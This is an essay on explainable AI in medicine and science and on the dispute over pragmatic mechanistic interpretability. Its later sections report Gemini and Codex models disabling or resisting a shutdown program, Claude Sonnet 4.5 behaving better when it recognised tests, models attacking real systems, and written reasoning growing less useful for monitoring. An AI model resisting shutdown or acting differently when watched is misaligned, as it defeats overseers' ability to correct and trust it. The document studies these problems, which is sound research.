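A system can be reliable in general and still be wrong about the patient in front of the doctor. Only about 20 per cent of the patients Sepsis Watch put in its high-risk group had sepsis, and the Model Facts sheet doesn't show the physician which of five such patients has it. The nurses seem to have noticed this, because they began reading each patient's records before phoning, which nobody had planned.

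In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations of individual outputs can help fill this gap. Suppose an explanation shows that the AI treated as harmless a blood test result that worries the doctor. The doctor then has a reason to reject this prediction, even if the system is usually right. Cinà and colleagues think this works best with medical records, where each input has a clear meaning. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, doctors can't tell whether the AI recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Doctors who reject individual predictions can also report what they saw, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients.

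The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that explanations are useful only to people who know which reasons are good ones, and that anyone who knows this could write the reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down rules for them. Most of us can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, but no one has managed to write exact rules for what a cat looks like. This answers Robbins's objection, but it also confirms that the doctor must have knowledge that the AI lacks about at least one of the reasons.

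An attribution for an individual output can stop a doctor from acting on a misleading prediction, even if it doesn't fully explain the model. Theunissen and Browning discuss a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals treated people with asthma sooner and more intensively. An attribution would have named asthma as a reason for the low risk without mentioning the extra care, so they conclude that it wouldn't have helped. But a doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would see that something was wrong and wouldn't send the patient home because of that prediction. The doctor would still need the institutional explanation to understand the model.

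People can also catch such errors if they know a model's general limitations. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, gave 23 clinicians ten invented cases of cancer patients with COVID-19. A model advised whether to admit each patient, and explained its advice in the last five cases. In two cases it wrongly advised sending the patient home, because it considered only how severe the COVID-19 was and ignored complications of cancer treatment. A clinician who knew about this limitation and saw that the patient had just had chemotherapy could reject the advice without an explanation of the individual output. However, a general description of the model wouldn't reveal a mistyped test result, whereas an attribution might.

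In the same study, 91 per cent of the clinicians said that an explanation of individual recommendations was important, and 96 per cent wanted to know how uncertain the model was. But the explanations did not significantly change their trust in the model or how well they felt they understood it, though the study was small.

### Deciding whether to act

A doctor who has a reliable system and a clear explanation still has to decide what to do. Páez describes trust as accepting an output and acting on it, a decision that also depends on the person's interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk. So two doctors with the same information can reasonably decide differently.

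Suppose a system advises sending a patient home, and such advice is right 90 per cent of the time. One doctor thinks that sending home a patient who needs treatment is 20 times as bad as keeping one who doesn't. If we count an unnecessary stay as a harm of 1, following the advice has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and ignoring it has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This doctor should keep the patient. Another doctor, whose patients live next to the hospital and can return quickly, may think the first mistake is only five times as bad as the second. The expected harm of following the advice is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so this doctor should send the patient home.

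The first doctor already knows how reliable the system is, so persuading the doctor to trust it more would be a mistake. An explanation could justify a different decision by giving evidence about this patient. Suppose it let the doctor rule out the usual causes of error and raised the probability that the advice was right to 97 per cent. The expected harm of following the advice would then fall to 0.6 and that of ignoring it would rise to 0.97, so the doctor should send the patient home.

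Experiments on appropriate reliance usually count every error equally and judge each decision by its outcome. By that standard, the first doctor relies too little on the system whenever a patient who stayed turns out to have been well. A hospital that chose its explanations by this measure could end up with doctors who make fewer mistakes in total but send home more people who needed treatment.

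## Explaining to learn about the world

Biologists who train a neural network to detect a disease in blood samples usually want the network to help them explain the disease. A refused loan applicant asks what the lender's model did, so a true account of the model can fully answer the question. But the biologists may learn nothing about the disease from a true account of their network, because the network could be detecting something that merely accompanies the disease, such as the way one hospital stores its samples.

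### Explaining a model and explaining with a model

Scientists explained things with models long before machine learning. In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan distinguish two ways of doing this. In a model explanation, the core of the model's content is also the core of the explanation. An explanation is model-induced if building or using the model was decisive in arriving at it, even if the explanation never mentions the model.

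Lawler and Sullivan give the example of honeybees, which tend to leave a food source when their honey stomachs are only partly full. Biologists studied this habit with a model that assumes an arbitrarily large population of bees, generations that never overlap, and natural selection as the only influence on the habit's evolution. In the model, bees do best if they get as much food as possible for the energy they spend, instead of gathering food as fast as possible. Visiting more flowers would lower this efficiency. The resulting explanation is that real bees maximise their energy efficiency. Because this explanation doesn't include the assumption of an arbitrarily large population, Lawler and Sullivan class it as model-induced. They conclude that the idealizations in such models don't show that explanations themselves may contain falsehoods.

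Räz similarly separates understanding a model from understanding the world with it. He adds that an explanation of the world that cites nothing about the model is an explanation without machine learning. By that standard, a scientist who gets an idea from a network and then confirms it by other means has an explanation of this kind. This is an advantage, because the scientist can defend the explanation without defending the network.

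### The evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from neural networks is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She calls this link uncertainty and considers it a bigger obstacle than opacity.

She starts with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling could run with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin represent people of two races. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated. The model shows that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions, but it doesn't show why any actual city is segregated. Tracking the path of each coin would not have helped researchers explain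 that. They needed evidence about why people really move house, and they obtained some limited evidence only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- **Moles.** One network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so the network can help explain why a doctor should take a sample from a particular mole.
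- **Medical records.** A network called Deep Patient predicts dozens of diseases from patients' records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order a test.
- **Faces.** A third network compared photographs of a gay man and a straight man from dating websites, and with five pictures of each it picked out the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

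We learn the most about a network's subject from the network for moles and the least from the one for faces. Since all three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan infers that how much we learn depends on the evidence connecting each network to the world.

Her critics reply that we can't assess that evidence without understanding the network. A network may do well on tests for a bad reason, as when the pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Researchers have to know which patterns a network uses before they can find out whether science supports them. The critics also question how much Deep Patient explains, because showing that diseases can be predicted from records doesn't identify even a possible cause of any disease.

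Sullivan's example of the faces supports the critics, because people could tell the evidence was weak partly from knowing that the network used grooming. She accepts that researchers need a general idea of what a network responds to, and thinks tools such as saliency maps can provide it. That looks optimistic, given the failures of saliency maps in earlier experiments. But she is right that even someone who understood the network's weights perfectly would need evidence from outside the network to know whether hormones affect faces.

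Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Neural networks learn from real data, so they already have a connection to the world that Schelling's coins lacked. But researchers don't know the causal mechanisms behind the patterns a network finds, and Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. The model for predicting recovery of consciousness that Nyrup and Robinson discussed fits this description well, because anyone could read its formula but nobody knew why some of its predictors worked.

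### Why an attribution is not a cause

An invented example shows how a faithful explanation of a model can mislead someone about the world. An agronomist wants to predict wheat yields from two measurements of each field, the nitrogen in the soil and the greenness of the leaves, both on a scale from 0 to 4. Nitrogen increases the yield and makes the leaves greener, but greenness itself does not affect the yield. The true yield is 2 tonnes per hectare plus 1.5 tonnes for each point of nitrogen.

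Suppose the measurements of nitrogen (N) and greenness (G) are equal in every field in the data. Training could then produce any of the three models below, and all three would predict the yields perfectly. The attributions explain why a field that scores 3 on both measurements yields 3 tonnes more than the average field, which scores 1 on both.

| Model | Tonnes attributed to nitrogen | Tonnes attributed to greenness | Predicted gain from dyeing the leaves one point greener |
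|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1.5N | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 1.5G | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 + 0.75N + 0.75G | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

All these attributions are faithful to their models, but only those for the first model match the causes of the yield. A farmer who dyed the leaves green would not get more wheat, whatever the model predicted. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. The second model would have predicted more wheat if the leaves had been greener, but greener leaves would not themselves have increased the yield.

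To reveal the difference between the models, the agronomist has to separate leaf colour from nitrogen, for example by dyeing the leaves in some fields or by planting a variety that stays pale however much nitrogen it gets. Testing on more fields of the same kind wouldn't work because all three models would pass, and neither would adding fertiliser, which raises both measurements together.

The lender's model doesn't raise this problem for a refused applicant, because the loan decision depends on the model's score. Correcting a missed payment changes the decision even if missed payments don't cause anyone to default. A patient's health, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a model predicts. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) uses a framework that separates describing, predicting and explaining. It argues that XAI methods are good at describing how a medical model works but limited in explaining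 why it works in terms of biological causes. The paper therefore casts doubt on whether they can give patients useful advice. Even if high levels of some protein raise a patient's predicted risk, lowering them may not make the patient healthier.

Biologists have run into this problem with models such as Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from the activity of genes in single cells. Researchers hoped these models would reveal which genes switch others on or off. They looked at attention, the numbers that set how much a model draws on one gene when it processes another. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that attention reflects which genes are active together and provides no unique information about which gene controls which. Two genes may be active together only because a third gene switches both of them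 on.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) adds that these models don't yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a cell's genes. It reports more promising results from models of proteins, but concludes that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Whether that limitation matters depends on how researchers use the explanation.

### A theorem about knots

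In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop. Some of these, such as a whole number called the signature, come from algebra, while others, such as the volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

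They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78 per cent of the knots they had kept for testing, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so the signature was probably related to the geometry. To see which measurements mattered, they calculated how sensitive the network's error was to each one and averaged the results over many knots. The error was most sensitive to the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ and to a third number λ, which together describe the geometry close to the knot. A new network that used only these three numbers did just as well.

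The attribution gave the mathematicians the ingredients but no formula. They worked out that they could combine the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. A simple linear model that used the slope alone also reached 78 per cent. They then conjectured that every hyperbolic knot K, a type that includes most knots, satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

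Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that are the same for all knots. Several large data sets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The researchers themselves constructed counterexamples from special braids. They then brought in the injectivity radius, inj, another geometric measurement that had scored high in the attribution, and proved that there is a constant c such that

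|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The proof of this result doesn't rely on the network. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses the case to illustrate an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are right. An opaque network can suggest an idea without weakening its justification, as long as the justification doesn't rely on the network. The false conjecture came from the same accurate network and the same attribution as the theorem, so the mathematicians couldn't have used either to tell which statement was true.

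Duede also argues that the attribution only saved computing time, because the researchers could have tried different combinations of measurements until they found the ones that predicted best. This may be right, but it doesn't make the attribution a poor explanation, because the mathematicians wanted to know where to look and they learned this from the attribution.

Researchers can sometimes get such a hint without explaining the network. In Duede's other case, seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It ranked a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best existing theory. The seismologists compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three quantities theorists had not considered relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None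 of the three was an input to the network, and the researchers didn't need to know whether it represented them internally. Scientists have to judge the revised theory by its own physics and predictions.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal activity for concepts that people could learn. They represented each concept as a direction in this activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a simple direction in which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

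This produced many candidate concepts, most of no use. The researchers wanted teachable concepts, so they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to be bad at the positions that illustrated a concept, get better after training on some of them, and then find the right moves in others. Choosing suitable students eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

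Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, and together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would have been lost. This answers the contrastive question of why AlphaZero took the detour rather than going straight to the square, and strong players can check the answer by working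 through the moves.

The experiment as a whole offers less independent confirmation than this puzzle does. Schut and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores show that the grandmasters learned to choose its moves more often. AlphaZero's wins are the reason to think those moves are good, and the study didn't test whether the grandmasters won more of their own games afterward. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. The four players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues point out that players at this level do so anyway.

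The grandmasters never received a description of the concepts, which the researchers found hard to put into words. On Nyrup and Robinson's account, the examples could still count as good explanations because they helped the players work out what to do in new positions. But a player who wanted to write a chess textbook would need more than the examples.

### A sign of Alzheimer's disease in the blood

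Blood contains DNA fragments that have escaped from cells. Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, can use these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. The interpretability company Goodfire examined the model's internals to learn how it does this, and found that the model relied mainly on patterns in fragment lengths.

Goodfire then tested this idea without Pleiades by training a simple model on fragment lengths alone. When the simple model compared a person with Alzheimer's to a person without it, it gave the person with Alzheimer's the higher score about 78 per cent of the time. According to Goodfire's web page *Life Sciences*, the simple model also works on an independent group of people. This second test is more important. If the original patients' blood had been stored longer than everyone else's, for instance, both models might have learned to detect storage time, and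 data from people whose samples had a different history could expose the mistake.

Even so, these tests confirm only that fragment length and Alzheimer's are correlated. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that the fragments reflect how cells die and how they package their DNA, so the disease plausibly changes them. But nobody has shown this by comparing how well two models predict. Like the greenness of the wheat, the lengths may be a sign of the disease without contributing to it.

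Doctors who want a blood test can rely on a reliable sign without settling that question, although Goodfire describes its study as a pilot, and a clinic would need stronger evidence. Researchers who want a treatment need to know what causes the change in the fragments and whether the same process damages the brain. The finding gives them a hypothesis to test.

### Familiar ideas and strange ones

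Scientists can more easily believe discoveries that fit what they already know, but they learn less from them. Because dermatologists had studied the appearance of moles for so long, the network for moles had strong evidence behind it, but much of what it learned was probably familiar to them. Doctors could learn more from Deep Patient because they often don't know why a patient develops a disease, but this also made it harder to tell whether the network had found anything real.

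Schut and colleagues faced a similar trade-off. They wanted concepts absent from human games, but concepts too remote from anything people know might be impossible to teach. They may therefore have missed some of AlphaZero's most original ideas.

It would be a mistake for researchers to resolve the trade-off by accepting explanations that make sense to them, because an attribution that matches a biologist's expectations may still be wrong, and one that looks absurd may be the discovery. How far they can reasonably pursue a strange idea depends on how well they can test it. Mathematicians can pursue an odd pattern because a proof or a counterexample may show whether it holds, and chess players can try out an odd move in an afternoon. A medical idea may take years of trials to test, so medical researchers can reasonably begin with ideas that existing biology makes plausible. But if they never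 tested any others, they would use AI only to confirm what they already believed.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Mathematical proof is the most reliable test of whether a claim is true, but checking a proof doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone can check every step and still be unable to say which of the proof's ideas make the theorem true.

The second discovery that Davies and colleagues describe shows how people can know something without understanding it. It concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which mathematicians attach to pairs of permutations (ways of reordering a list). According to a conjecture that had stood for 40 years, one can calculate each polynomial from a certain diagram of points and arrows, even without labels. A neural network predicted the polynomials from the diagrams fairly well. Attribution then showed that one kind of arrow appeared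 more often than expected in the parts of the diagrams that most influenced the network's predictions. The reason wasn't obvious at first, but thinking about it led the mathematicians to discover that every diagram splits into two parts, a cube in several dimensions and a diagram of the same kind for a shorter list. They proved that the polynomial can be calculated from these two parts.

The proof covers one way of splitting each diagram. Further tests suggested that every split of this type gives the right polynomial, which would settle the old conjecture. A computer confirmed this for about 3 million diagrams and more than 130,000 others sampled from longer lists, but in 2021 the researchers had not proved it.

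Millions of successful checks are a good reason to believe that a pattern holds, although large data sets had also supported the false conjecture about knots. The checks don't explain why the pattern holds. A proof would remove the doubt, but it might not explain why either if it only worked through a long list of cases.

Nyrup and Robinson hold that understanding is the ability to draw inferences. On this view, mathematicians who understand a proof can identify the ideas it depends on and adapt them to other problems. The knot theorem gave them a new quantity to adapt, the natural slope, which has a geometric meaning and which Davies and colleagues expected to be useful elsewhere.

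Hempel's comparison of explanation to proof overlooks that a valid proof could be too long for anyone to follow, and so explain little to the people who most want an explanation. Even if this is a fact about the readers and not about the proof, as a follower of Hempel could answer, mathematicians need to know what a proof is for when they choose which kind to look for. Any valid proof is enough for someone who only wants to use a theorem as a step in another argument, but finding out why the theorem holds may require a better one.

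## Whether usefulness is enough: the dispute in mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, disagree about how much understanding they should aim for. Many once hoped to describe every computation in a network. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team no longer had this aim. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and judges its work by results on measurable tasks.

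### Two claims called pragmatism

Pragmatists about explanation hold that an explanation's quality depends on its purpose. Nanda and colleagues claim that measurable usefulness should decide which research projects continue.

One can hold either view without the other. A follower of Hempel, who thinks the best explanation of a network is the same for everyone, could still want researchers to work on measurable tasks because doing so would help them notice their mistakes sooner. A pragmatist about explanation could still want researchers to take whole networks apart, because nobody knows what people will ask about a model next year and a full description would help answer whatever they ask.

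Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count van Fraassen, Potochnik, and Nyrup and Robinson among the forerunners of pragmatic interpretability. Like its proponents, Nyrup and Robinson care about what people can do with an explanation. But they define what makes a system explainable to an audience, and someone could accept their definition and still think a laboratory should spend ten years on basic science.

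### From distant goals to proxy tasks

The DeepMind team wants artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to turn out well for humanity. Because the team can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, it picks a nearer goal that would help, which it calls a North Star. To track progress towards that goal, it then picks a proxy task that can be measured on current models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star.

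| Goal for future models | Proxy task on current models | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Find hidden goals | Give a model a secret goal and see whether investigators can discover it | They may find it just by searching the training documents for suspicious ones |
| Detect deception | Catch models lying in ordinary use, for example about having faked a test | A detector may catch only models that write down their intention to lie |
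| Stop models from behaving differently in tests | Suppress this behaviour in a model that shows it | The method may change the model's behaviour in other ways |

The team changed course partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards complete descriptions. One obstacle is that networks often compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes it hard to measure what the component does. Current models had also become more interesting to study, because some recognise when they are being tested or cheat on tasks. And researchers had obtained useful results while understanding only a small part of a model.

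The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there because they only wanted to know whether the behaviour had a harmless explanation. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

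### Why the team put sparse autoencoders lower on its list

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few candidate concepts. It hoped these tools would make any part of a model's activity readable, and it measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed the original activity from a small number of concepts.

The reconstructions became more accurate, but the team couldn't tell what the improvement meant, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the concepts were useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this turned out to be mostly false.

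Sparse autoencoders did better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying why language models make up facts found concepts that were active when a model had information about the person or thing in the prompt. Altering these concepts could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. The team concluded that the tools are useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better by collecting examples of it. It gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because they weren't useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

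This conclusion about sparse autoencoders is reasonable and fits the audits in which they sometimes led investigators to a fault nobody had suggested. It is weaker evidence against trying to understand whole networks, because another way of decomposing them might work better.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less likely to recognise the tests, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

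The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and they used a simple method. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although DeepMind's researchers would once have expected them to. Google DeepMind therefore presents the audit as evidence that partial understanding and simple tools can be enough.

However, it takes some understanding to know what the 8 per cent means. The adjustment might have directly made the model behave worse, as well as making it less aware that it was being tested. Suppose the same adjustment raised the model's rate of misbehaviour from 1 to 6 per cent in conversations it already took to be real. Most of the 8 per cent could then be a side effect. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. They also report that several other adjustments stopped the model from mentioning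 the tests without making it behave worse, so Lindsey's team had to investigate further to find out what was going on.

The audit still mattered, because it gave Anthropic a reason not to believe the score of 0 per cent. Finding that reason required much less understanding than accurately estimating how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### When a metric replaces understanding

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers who judge their work by a metric will stop asking whether they have understood anything. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and simpler methods often score just as well. If only the score counts, researchers will drop projects that taught them something about the model but didn't beat a simpler method, and keep ones that scored well even if nobody knows why.

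*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that illustrates the worry. One language model describes another model's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. AI agents that used the tool did better than agents with other methods on a benchmark for finding faults. But a reader can't tell from a description such as "the model suspects a test" alone whether the activity contained that suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods, which they might not have done if they had cared only about the benchmark.

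Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. They cite the exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. A researcher can also use a hypothesis about a model to make a falsifiable prediction and test it.

They give an example from research on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Researchers compared such a model with its version from before this training, and suspected that the earlier version could already go back and correct itself but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they had the earlier version write the answers and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. By measuring performance on a task, the researchers got evidence about what the training taught the model.

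The reply works best if understanding is the ability to draw inferences, as Nyrup and Robinson hold. On that view, a researcher who can't predict anything new about a model has little claim to understand it. But one successful prediction tests only a few of the inferences someone might need to draw. The reply also shows only that researchers can choose tasks that test understanding, and a laboratory under pressure to show results may prefer tasks that don't.

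### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning research around its expected benefits leads people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. They would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that seemed likely to work within ten years.

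Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true of the most important discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. They think that some researchers should do it, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. They suggest that researchers who follow their curiosity set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task that could confirm what they have found, and usually move on if there is none.

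Nanda and colleagues' account of Lindsey's team partly supports Ngo. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two exploring how a model represents the helpful assistant it plays, without any clear goal. They found a pattern of activity that they could test as a way to make models harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues admit that this project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a proxy task. They reply that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

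Nanda and colleagues combine two requirements that Ngo's examples help to separate. Researchers should test their ideas against something objective, and they should work on problems that matter for AI safety. Darwin could have met the first requirement by predicting what fossils people would find, but he couldn't have named a practical use for his theory in advance. Nanda and colleagues say that even researchers who want only scientific understanding should test their ideas, and Ngo's objection gives no reason to doubt this. He objects to the second requirement, and that dispute is mostly about how many researchers should do each kind of work. The team has little evidence on this and concedes that it can't easily tell how crowded each approach is.

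### Whether success carries over to new models

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will exploit its quirks. They advise researchers to test their methods in different conditions, to ask regularly how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. But all these tests use current models, so a method that passes them may still fail on the models it is meant for.

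Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers can say more about when a result should generalize if they state exactly which causal claim they are making. They apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of claims to the question of why a language model refuses some requests.

| What researchers find | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of activity predicts refusals | The pattern carries information about refusal | The model decides there whether to refuse |
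| Changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect in the conditions tested | This is the mechanism behind refusals, or the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular request | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work for other requests |

Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often make a stronger kind of claim than their evidence supports. For example, a sparse autoencoder finds one way to describe a model's activity using few concepts, but researchers may present these as the concepts the model uses, even though other sets might fit the activity equally well. If a text's topic and tone always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can determine which of them a pattern of activity represents. Researchers have to find or create cases in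 which only one of them changes.

They also warn that words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" are ambiguous unless researchers state what they measured and what they changed. The same complaint applies to a pragmatist who reports only that a method works, since readers need to know which change had which effect on which inputs. The result for Sonnet 4.5 is evidence of the second kind in the table. It supports the claim that a particular adjustment raised misbehaviour to about 8 per cent on particular tests. Anyone who concludes that the same adjustment will expose a future model is also assuming that the model will represent tests in a similar way.

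Joshi and colleagues present their proposal as complementary to pragmatic interpretability, and it is. Researchers can use proxy tasks to find out whether a method works now, and a causal analysis to identify what must stay the same for it to keep working. The analysis can't show that those things will stay the same. For a model that nobody has trained yet, researchers can only state that assumption and check it once the model exists.

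### Virtues that a score leaves out

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) offer defenders of fuller understanding a different standard. They draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation of a neural network, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify seemingly unrelated facts. They ask researchers to define simplicity more clearly and to look for unifying explanations.

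They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account. A compact proof guarantees that a model reaches a certain level of accuracy, without checking every possible input. Researchers can keep the proof short only by using what they know about how the model works, so a short proof of a strong guarantee is evidence that they understand something about it. The first such proofs covered very small networks, far simpler than commercial models.

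A list of virtues lets researchers value an explanation that doesn't yet improve any score, but it doesn't settle which virtue matters most when they conflict. For a pragmatist, that depends on who will use the explanation and for what. An auditor who has to decide about one suspicious answer needs an explanation that is accurate about that answer, even if it applies to nothing else. A researcher who expects to study many later models has more use for a unifying explanation, and may accept some inaccuracy to get it.

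### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to fully understand how neural networks work. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science.

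An important difference between Lindsey's reasons and DeepMind's is Lindsey's worry that reading a model's written reasoning will stop working as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues praised this method as simple and surprisingly powerful. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

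Both teams now choose research for its usefulness, but this doesn't require them to use the same methods. The simplest method that works today may fail on the next model, and a laboratory that waits until then to study the model's internals may not have better tools ready. The principle of trying simple methods first must therefore allow some work on tools that aren't yet the best choice for any task.

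### Cammarata's case that networks are readable after all

The pragmatists' case rests partly on the belief that a nearly complete understanding is far out of reach. Nick Cammarata challenges this belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Many researchers had given up on studying individual neurons, the basic units of a network, because a neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an early image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks with too few neurons use the same ones to represent unrelated concepts, so researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate them.

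Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, thinks researchers misread the evidence. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one job that expanded step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never side by side. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

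Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found something similar by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Evangelist and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to have two jobs if we judge by when it is active, but it adds the same name in both cases, so it seems to have only one if we judge by its contribution.

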